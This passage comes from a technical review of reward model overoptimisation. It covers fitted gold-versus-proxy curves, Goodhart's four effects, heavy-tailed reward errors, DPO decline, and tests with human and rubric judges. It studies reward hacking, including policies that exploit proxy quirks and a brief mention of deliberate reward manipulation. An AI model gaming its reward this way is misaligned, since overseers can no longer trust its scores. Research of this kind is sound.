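The constants a and b are positive and differ for each method and each proxy. In both formulas, a sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts this improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the extended curve predicted the new gold scores well. This is much better evidence for the formula than fitting the whole range afterwards, because it would have been easy to find some formula that fitted.

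They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula's form. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. A power law also fitted, but it needed an extra constant. The reinforcement learning formula has no derivation and is best treated as a good description of the measured range.

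The proxy curves rose roughly in proportion to d but were harder to describe. No simple formula predicted them satisfactorily, and fits to the early part underestimated the later scores. The lack of a good formula matters less here because a developer can read the proxy score from the training log.

### Where the fitted curves peak

A smooth gold curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, multiplying out gives a × d − b × d², whose slope is a − 2b × d. The peak is therefore at

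d = a/(2b),

and putting this back into the formula gives a height of a²/(4b). A caption in Gao and colleagues' work labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the position of the maximum.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of a × d − b × d × log d is a − b × log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

with a height of b × exp(a/b − 1).

Some invented constants make this concrete. Let a be 1 and b be 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, and its height is 1.25. Suppose also that the proxy score simply equals d:

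| n | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gap between the proxy and gold scores widens from 0.13 at 4 draws to 2.00 at 60,000, mostly while the gold score is still rising or nearly flat. A large gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the gold score has begun to fall. The gold curve is so flat near its peak that every n from about 150 to 22,000 gives a score within 0.05 of the maximum. An experiment can therefore locate the peak only roughly, but missing it makes little difference to the gold score.

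The reinforcement learning example uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values. Since a/b − 1 is 2, the gold score peaks at d = e², or 7.4, which is 55 nats, and the peak's height is 1.48. The score doesn't return to its starting value until d reaches e³, at about 400 nats. The best-of-n example reaches the corresponding point at 25 nats, but that would take around 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning that runs too long can therefore leave a model worse than it started, while best-of-n usually becomes impractical long before that point.

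### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, and only b changed, falling as the proxies grew.

In the second peak formula, b is inside an exponential, so a small change in b has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering b by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.48 to 1.86. The same reduction in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.3 to 7.7 nats. A better proxy therefore allows much more training before the gold score starts to fall. A 10% error in estimating b can make the predicted KL at the peak half or double the true value, so extrapolating from the early part of a training run is risky.

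More training data for the proxy also helped, though the constants didn't follow such a clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on guessing. A reward model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The researchers checked whether too few updates were to blame, but repeating the same data made little difference. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on them four times gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score after optimisation.

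A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to how that particular model will behave under optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random initialisation and the order of the examples. Their losses were similar, and the model with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did show it. These results are a counterexample to a suspicion for which Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence, that held-out loss might determine how well a proxy withstands optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced it.

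The policy's size had a smaller effect than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation. The larger policy does not seem to have exploited the proxy sooner, since the two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL and the proxy-gold gaps were nearly identical. This is weak evidence about today's policies, because only two sizes were tested and the larger one is small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may no longer hold once a model is capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately.

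### When the decline does not appear

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their policy had 1.4 billion. Proxy size and data had similar effects to those in the original experiment, so the pattern was probably not peculiar to OpenAI's models.

The decline under best-of-n was hard to see until they reversed 25% of the proxy's training labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They could draw only 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. According to the formula, the gold reward for a proxy with a large a/b peaks beyond that limit, so a gold curve that rises throughout the experiment may still fall with more samples.

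The gold score does not always peak and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount ranks responses in the same order as the gold judgement, so best-of-n can't lower the gold score however large n becomes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions under which the gold score must eventually decline. The two fitted formulas always produce a peak because b is positive, and b was positive in these experiments because the proxies had worse faults than a constant offset.

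### How the peak grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues left open how much gold score a developer gains by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

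A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt, which the gold model labelled. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold gain.

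That peak gain was approximately a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation among ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a formula using the square root of M and 57.1% for one using M itself. Returns therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises the square root of log M by 0.42, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by only 0.34 and takes 50 times as many new labels.

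The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. With the smallest proxy, a formula using plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, and its fit was not statistically significantly different from that of the square-root formula. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better, and the difference was statistically significant.

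The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over the measured range, but they diverge beyond it. At 300 million comparisons, a thousand times the largest set, the square-root version predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the log M version predicts 111%. This difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for that many labels, but few will ever face that decision.

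Aouad and colleagues also derived the square root from a simplified mathematical model. In that model, the KL at which gold reward peaks grows in proportion to log M, which would give developers a rule for how far to optimise. However, their experiments tested the height of the peak but not its position. They also increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

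They also did not train a policy. To check their best-of-n results, they took the 8,192 responses to each prompt and weighted each one by the exponential of its proxy score times a constant. This imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, and it gave much the same results. But PPO falls well short of that ideal, and in Gao and colleagues' data it follows a different curve from best-of-n. No one has yet tested whether the peak of a real training run grows in the same way, or what happens when people supply the labels.

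### What synthetic gold can and cannot show

When a model's scores are defined as the truth, the gold score contains no error by definition. It also takes little enough computation to score millions of responses, and researchers can change the proxy's size or data while holding everything else fixed. Such experiments showed that larger proxies and more comparisons delay the decline in gold score, which would be very hard to establish with human raters alone.

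But a synthetic curve measures how well a proxy copies another model. In the sponge riddle, the gold model gave the correct answer, "a sponge", a score of 0.48 and the pothole answer, which was the 30,000th draw, a score of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as an improvement, although a person who knows the riddle would disagree.

Errors like this can pass from the gold model to the proxy through the labels. If the gold model prefers long answers regardless of content, the proxy learns the same preference from its labels, and both scores rise as responses get longer. The proxy-gold gap in a synthetic experiment therefore includes only the proxy's mistakes in learning from the gold model, not the gold model's own errors that the proxy copied. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people intend as a second source of overoptimisation, which their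 experiment leaves out. They add that correlation between reward models may limit how far the results apply to real training. All their models shared the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for gold and proxy, which makes shared weaknesses from pretraining less likely, but their proxies could still learn the gold model's errors from its labels.

Clean synthetic labels may also make the proxy's task too easy. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled pairs consistently, while human labellers disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. When Coste and colleagues reversed some of the labels in their experiment, the decline in gold reward became visible. For both reasons, a peak at 50 nats with synthetic labels is not grounds for stopping a run with human labels at the same point.

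## Why true quality peaks while the training reward still rises

The timing of the gold peak is partly a matter of arithmetic. Put both scores on a common scale and call the proxy score minus the gold score the gap. Then

gold = proxy − gap.

If the curves are smooth, the gold slope equals the proxy slope minus the slope of the gap between them. At a gold peak in the middle of a run, the gold slope is zero, so the proxy and the gap have equal slopes. The proxy is therefore still rising at the gold peak if and only if the gap is still widening.

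In the invented best-of-n example above, the proxy score is d and the gold score is d − 0.2d², so the gap between them is 0.2d², which has a slope of 0.4d. At d = 1, the gap grows by 0.4 per unit of proxy score, so the gold score rises by 0.6. At d = 2.5, the gap grows as fast as the proxy score, and the gold score peaks. At d = 3, the gap grows by 1.2 per unit of proxy score, so the gold score falls by 0.2.

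The argument assumes that both curves are smooth, that each has one peak, and that they share a scale. It also works without smoothness, because between any two checkpoints the gold score falls if the gap grows by more than the proxy does. We need the single peaks to conclude that the proxy peaks later than the gold score. The common scale matters less at the gold peak than elsewhere. Doubling the proxy's scale can change whether the gap was widening early in the run, but at the gold peak it doubles the gap's slope without changing its sign.

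The proxy score can also peak at the same time as the gold score, or before it. If the proxy is the gold score plus a constant, the two peaks coincide. If the gap (proxy minus gold) is falling at the gold peak, the proxy has already started to fall. For example, with x for training progress, a gold score of 4x − x² peaks at x = 2 and a proxy score of 3x − x² peaks at x = 1.5. It is unusual for a training reward to peak first, because the optimisation pushes it up. Under best-of-n, the average proxy score can't fall as n grows. Nor can it fall during gradient training with exact gradients and very small steps, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). A real run can still lose proxy reward if it becomes unstable, or if the developer tightens the KL penalty partway through.

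If the gold score peaks in the middle of a run, the proxy is therefore very likely still rising at that point. Why the gold score peaks at all depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes, not on the arithmetic.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four effects in 2018, and Gao and colleagues applied the division to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happened to overrate it, so the top-scoring responses are on average worse than their scores suggest.

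Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a correlation breaks it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its reward without improving quality by writing longer answers that are no more informative.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held for ordinary responses fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, but not at ten times those lengths. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

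Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. The invented content rules that got top marks from gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' experiment are closer to such manipulation. But reinforcement of whatever scored well is enough to explain them, even if the policy planned nothing.

### Noise causes a shortfall but no decline

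The effect of noise can be calculated. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Among responses whose proxy score is a given amount above average, the expected gold gain is then

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)],

where Var is the variance among the starting model's responses. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 2 predicts a gold gain of 1. If the error has three times the variance of the gold score, the same proxy gain predicts only 0.5.

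Suppose the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by 2.5 on average and the gold score by 1.25, while best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. The gap keeps widening as n grows, but the gold score still rises half as much as the proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. This explains why the gold score falls short of the proxy score, but not why it would peak, because under normal noise a larger n still raises the gold score on average.

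Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their curves. This kind of noise can't make the gold score fall, but their gold scores did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or something else caused the drop.

### Errors outside the training data

Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline, though they did not test this. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that the starting model was likely to write. Optimisation then changes which responses the policy writes. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this also changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

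For example, suppose that answers to some question are best at 300 words, but the comparisons include only answers of 100 to 200 words. Longer is better throughout that range, and the reward model extends the trend in a straight line:

| Answer length | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 200 words | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 300 words | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 400 words | 15 | 9 | 6 |
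| 500 words | 18 | 6 | 12 |

The reward model makes no errors on its training range, so a held-out test drawn from the same range would show none. Between 300 and 400 words, the proxy score rises by 3, but the gap between it and the gold score grows by 4, so the gold score falls by 1.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the constant a in the fitted formulas to regressional Goodhart, since from the start noise reduces how much gold reward each unit of proxy reward brings. They attribute most of b, which bends the curve down, to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, b fell as reward model size increased because larger models extrapolate better.

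The attribution leads to a prediction about retraining. Suppose the developer divides a run into k stages, each covering a distance of d/k. Before every stage after the first, the developer collects fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and trains a new reward model. If a and b are the same in every stage and the distances add up, the gold score under reinforcement learning becomes

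gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

Fresh comparisons would add b × d × log k, reducing the damage from extrapolation but not the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. They note that the formula must fail when k is large, because each stage would then be too short for the fitted curve to apply.

### Upper limits on the gold gain

Aouad and colleagues derived two limits on how much gold reward any policy could gain in a simplified model. In this model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses without knowing these scores.

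One limit depends on the KL divergence, K. It follows from the fact that a KL divergence can't be negative:

1. Take any quantity f that depends on the response. Multiply the starting policy's probabilities by exp(f) and divide by Z, the starting policy's average of exp(f), so that they sum to one.
2. The divergence of the trained policy from this reweighted policy is K − (average f under the trained policy) + log Z. Since it can't be negative, the average of f is at most K + log Z.
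3. Let f be t times a response's gold score above the starting average, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, log Z is then t²σ²/2.
4. Dividing by t gives gold gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 2 at a divergence of 2 nats and at most 4 at 8 nats. Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence, even with a perfect reward model.

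The other limit depends on the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M different responses. In this model a comparison reveals nothing about any other response, so a policy can expect to gain only by choosing among responses that appeared in the data. If each response suits a given prompt with probability p, at most 2pM of them are available on average. Let G be the gain from the best available response, or zero if none beats the average. Then exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × gain) over the available responses, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so the average of G is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This has the same form as step 4, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Combining the two limits gives

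gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the gain from 600 comparisons is at most 2.3, and divergence beyond 2.6 nats can't raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.2 and the divergence threshold is 8.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues warn that a developer who moves further than the data support risks overoptimisation. But the limit flattens at that point, so a gold score that levels off is as consistent with it as one that falls. The model also leaves out a reward model's main strength, learning from some responses what makes others good. The number p is only a crude substitute for this.

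Their proof also includes a proxy that rules out a decline on average. This proxy scores each response by its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Any policy that uses only those comparisons then has equal expected gold and proxy scores, so raising one raises the other. Optimising harder may not improve the gold score, but on average it won't lower it. In the earlier noise example, the developer could get such a proxy by halving every deviation from the average.

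This kind of calibration is harder to keep than to achieve. Suppose that, among the starting model's responses to a prompt, those with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 3, and likewise at every other score. Best-of-n selects by proxy score alone, so it preserves this match. PPO can change which responses the policy writes at each score. If it replaces sound answers with padded ones that also have a proxy score of 3, the proxy is no longer calibrated, even though the reward model is the same.

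### When best-of-n makes responses worse

Best-of-n is simple enough to show exactly which proxy errors make the gold score decline. Let u again be a response's proxy percentile among the starting model's responses, from 0 to 1. The chosen response's percentile has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the proxy's errors affect the expected gold score only through the average gold score at each percentile.

Increasing n slightly moves probability from responses below u = exp(−1/n) to responses above it. At n = 10, the boundary is about the 90th percentile. The gold score stops rising when the responses above the boundary are, with suitable weights, no better than those losing probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* expresses this as an integral that equals zero at the peak, and distinguishes four patterns:

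| Gold score from the lowest to the highest proxy percentile | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Gold keeps improving |
| Rises, then falls | Gold improves, then declines |
| Falls, then rises | Gold declines, then improves |
| Falls throughout | Gold declines from the start |

The middle two patterns depend on where gold changes direction. If gold stops rising at the 20th percentile, its peak could be at a value of n below 1, so a developer would see only the decline.

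The paper's claim that the gold curve turns at most once for any bounded gold score is too strong. Suppose the gold score is 1 up to the 50th percentile, 0 from there to the 90th, 1 again up to the 99.9th and 0 above that. The average gold score is then 0.60 for one draw, 0.39 for three, 0.95 for 50 and 0.37 for 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim holds if the gold score turns at most once across the percentiles. Without that condition, a developer who sees the average gold score fall can't be sure that it won't rise again.

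In one of the paper's experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. The researchers set the gold score equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. The average gold score under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

In a similar calculation, the gold score equals the percentile, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless. The average gold score is 0.45 for one draw, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.07 by 50, because at least one worthless response is then almost always among the candidates. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, the peak comes at about 30 draws, so making worthless responses 50 times rarer delays the peak only seven- or eightfold. In general, the peak comes near 1/√ε draws, where ε is the worthless share, because the gain from each extra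 draw shrinks quickly while the risk of drawing a worthless response keeps growing.

### Rare but enormous errors

Normal noise can't cause a decline because very large errors are so improbable that a high proxy score still suggests a good response. Other kinds of noise behave differently. Suppose gold scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exactly right except that it adds 100 points to one response in 1,000, chosen at random. Then consider only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold:

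| Proxy threshold | Average gold score above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

Among responses that score above a threshold of 2, good ones outnumber overrated ordinary ones by more than 20 to 1. Above a threshold of 4, good responses are so rare that almost all the responses are overrated ordinary ones. The gold score peaks and then falls almost to its starting value, even though the scoring error is independent of quality.

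Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for errors that are independent of the gold score. The result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/x³ does. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the gold score's, then under some technical conditions, raising the proxy threshold eventually brings the average gold score back to that of the starting model. If the error's tail is light enough and gold scores have no upper limit, the average gold score instead grows without limit.

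When proxy scores have a heavy tail, a KL penalty does not prevent the proxy reward from rising with almost no gain in gold score. Suppose the probability that a response from the starting model has a proxy score above x is 1/x³. A policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases its average proxy score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. With a threshold of a million and a probability of one in a million, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. If the tail instead shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ˣ, the first change requires a divergence of about 1 nat. With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence at the same time. The gold scores of such policies hardly differ from the starting model's, because the gold gain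 is at most σ√(2K), which shrinks with the divergence K.

This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow in an ordinary run with a KL penalty. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence fixed, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because a rare exploit can become more extreme without increasing the divergence.

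They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for randomly generated text and for a chat model's responses mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. A search for text that the larger model would overrate found a sequence scoring 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so there could be larger errors elsewhere.

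A decline doesn't require heavy tails. Judge models that score from 0 to 9 and rubric rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce enormous scores, yet Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both saw gold scores fall under such rewards.

If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score should keep rising, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality, so that whatever made the proxy overrate a response also tended to make the response worse. They acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. But dependent errors would fit the padded answers and repeated phrases that researchers have found in overoptimised text.

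A proxy can fail under strong selection even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad responses but has normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2, for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors have light tails, yet under strong selection nearly all the top-scoring responses are middling ones with large positive errors, so the gold score stays bounded however strict the selection becomes.

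### Harmless and helpful errors

Some of the gap may already be present in the starting model, as with the harmless proxy R + c (the gold score plus a constant). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* therefore suggests subtracting the initial gap from later ones to leave the part that optimisation added, which is always zero for R + c.

Best-of-n also picks the same response under any distortion of the gold score that preserves the order of the responses to each prompt, but such a distortion can change which policy is favoured by training across many prompts. Suppose one policy always gets a gold score of 2, and another gets 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. If the proxy is the square of the gold score, the uneven policy averages 4.5 on the proxy and the steady one 4, although the uneven policy's average gold score is 1.5. A model that can't do well on every prompt at once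 may therefore learn the worse behaviour from a proxy that ranks every pair of responses correctly.

Some errors even speed up training. Shang and colleagues studied policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, each update changes a response's logit (the number that the softmax function converts into a probability) in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

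A common response with a modest advantage can therefore gain more than a rare response with a large one. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, a bad answer 39% and the best answer 1%, with gold scores of 0.5, 0 and 1. The average score is 0.31. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.69, or 0.007. Training on the correct reward makes the best answer rarer at first, and the policy can spend a long time giving the mediocre answer.

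If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, only the best answer has a positive advantage, so its probability grows from the start. In this example, the average gold score dips slightly at first, but the policy reaches the best answer sooner. Whether the error helps therefore depends on how long training lasts.

Shang and colleagues also identify scoring errors that make little difference. If a response is wrongly scored below the starting policy's average, training generally doesn't move the policy toward it, which does little damage unless that response was the best one. A wrong score for a very improbable response has a negligible effect within a given training time, because the update is proportional to the response's probability. The longer the training, the more improbable the response must be for their guarantee to hold. Best-of-n lacks this protection because it selects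 a rare response with the top score whenever that response is drawn.

These proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network. In a real policy, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones, so a rare exploit may become common because it resembles something the policy already writes. Shang and colleagues tested whether the idea is useful in practice by weighting a reward model's ranking mistakes by how much they should hurt training. The weighted measures usually predicted a policy's later performance better than plain accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

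### What an early gold peak requires

For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, a single condition covers most of these cases. That policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(λ × proxy score), where λ is 1/β, so a lighter penalty means a larger λ. As λ increases, each response's probability grows in proportion to how far its proxy score is above the policy's current average. The average gold score for a prompt therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy scores among the responses that the policy currently gives. Since gold is proxy minus gap,

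rate of change of gold = Var(proxy) − Cov(gap, proxy).

The gold score falls once the covariance between the gap and the proxy exceeds the proxy's variance, which means that each extra point of proxy reward comes, on average, with more than one extra point of overrating. When the proxy is R + c, the covariance is zero. When the proxy adds normal noise with the same variance as the gold score, the covariance stays at half the proxy's variance however large λ becomes, so the gold score keeps rising. In the answer-length example, the gold score falls above 300 words because each extra point of proxy reward there brings more than one point of error.

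The peak is early only if this happens while λ is still small. The overrated responses must be bad, not just worse than they seem. They must also be common enough under the starting model, or close enough to what it already writes, for moderate optimisation to find them. The gold score also starts to fall sooner if optimising the proxy can add little more real quality, since further proxy reward then has to come mostly from errors.

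Whether further training raises the gold score depends on the covariance between proxy and gold scores among the current policy's responses, so a reward model's accuracy on the starting model's responses is a poor guide to it. A developer can estimate this covariance by drawing several responses to each prompt from a late checkpoint and checking whether those with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores. A positive result doesn't guarantee that the next update will help, because PPO doesn't follow the ideal policy exactly. If the responses with higher proxy scores already have lower gold scores, further training on the same reward will probably lower the gold score.

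## The same pattern with human raters, direct preference training and rubrics

In their synthetic experiments, Gao and colleagues used a reward model's scores as the gold judgements, so the curves could not show whether people would have seen the same decline. Runs with other gold judgements are harder to interpret because they usually have fewer checkpoints and researchers rarely repeat them. But these runs use such different proxies, policies and judges that a pattern they share is unlikely to come from synthetic labels.

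### Human raters

Stiennon and colleagues produced the first such curve, before the synthetic ones, using models that summarised Reddit posts. The proxy was their reward model, and the gold judgement was the share of a policy's summaries that labellers preferred to the posters' own. That share rose with light optimisation and then fell as optimisation continued, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

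The same method could also work well. In the main results, labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about five percentage points.

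This curve's main weakness is that its proxy and its gold judgement both came from labellers with the same training. Stiennon and colleagues taught their labellers to judge summaries as the researchers did, and labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons. The curve shows that the reward model stopped predicting what such labellers would choose, but not whether the labellers were missing something.

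In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic checked for overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score was lower. This comparison can reveal when a policy is exploiting quirks of one half of the data, but it can miss a mistake that labellers made throughout, because that would affect both models. Splitting the data also leaves less for training the model that supplies the reward, which makes that model easier to exploit.

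The policies in both experiments were small by current standards. The later experiments described here use judge models for the gold score, which makes it affordable to test many more checkpoints.

### Direct preference training

DPO's proxy is the implicit reward, β × log[p(y)/q(y)], which compares the policy's probability for a response with the starting model's. Its curve depends on whose responses are averaged. Suppose again that a model starts at 50% A and 50% B and moves to 90% A. Over the policy's own responses, log[p(y)/q(y)] averages 0.37, which is the KL divergence. Over the starting model's responses, it averages 0.5 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.51. Developers usually fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses before DPO, so the preferred responses resemble the starting model's own. Their implicit reward therefore tends to fall even while the policy improves.

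Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, plotted the gold score against KL divergence instead. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The gold judgement came from GPT-4, which compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. They also tried two variants of DPO, called IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. If x is the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, the losses are:

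| Method | Loss | Loss at x = 1 | Loss at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | 1 − x, or zero if that is negative | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss always falls as x grows, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. SLiC's loss stops falling at x = 1, and IPO's loss rises again beyond that point.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO generally moved less far from the starting model and declined less than the other two. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which suggests that a loss that stops rewarding a wider difference isn't enough to prevent the decline.

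Most runs with a weak KL constraint performed best in the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the training data). They then got worse during the rest of that epoch, before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the timing of the peak is approximate.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d × (a − b × log d), also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and fall but don't favour either formula.

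The training statistics didn't predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. A penalty on length didn't remove the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. The experiment's main weakness is that its gold score came from a single judge model, GPT-4. It may have judged the unusual text of heavily trained policies more strictly, which could account for part of the decline.

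Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a hypothesis about why performance declines more with training on fixed comparisons than with training on fresh responses. For a policy close to its starting model, the loss is approximately a constant plus two terms, one that favours the preferred responses and one that penalises the squared difference between each pair's two log ratios, log[p(y)/q(y)].

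If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to that of a KL penalty. If they come from a fixed dataset, the term restrains the policy only on responses like those in the data. Training can then raise the probability of other responses, which no labeller has judged. Nguyen and colleagues checked this using a policy with only four possible responses. The gradients of the squared term and the KL penalty pointed in almost the same direction when β was high, but as β fell they diverged and could even oppose each other.

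### Rubrics with two judges

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the grader, and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test prompts came from benchmarks and were not in the training data.

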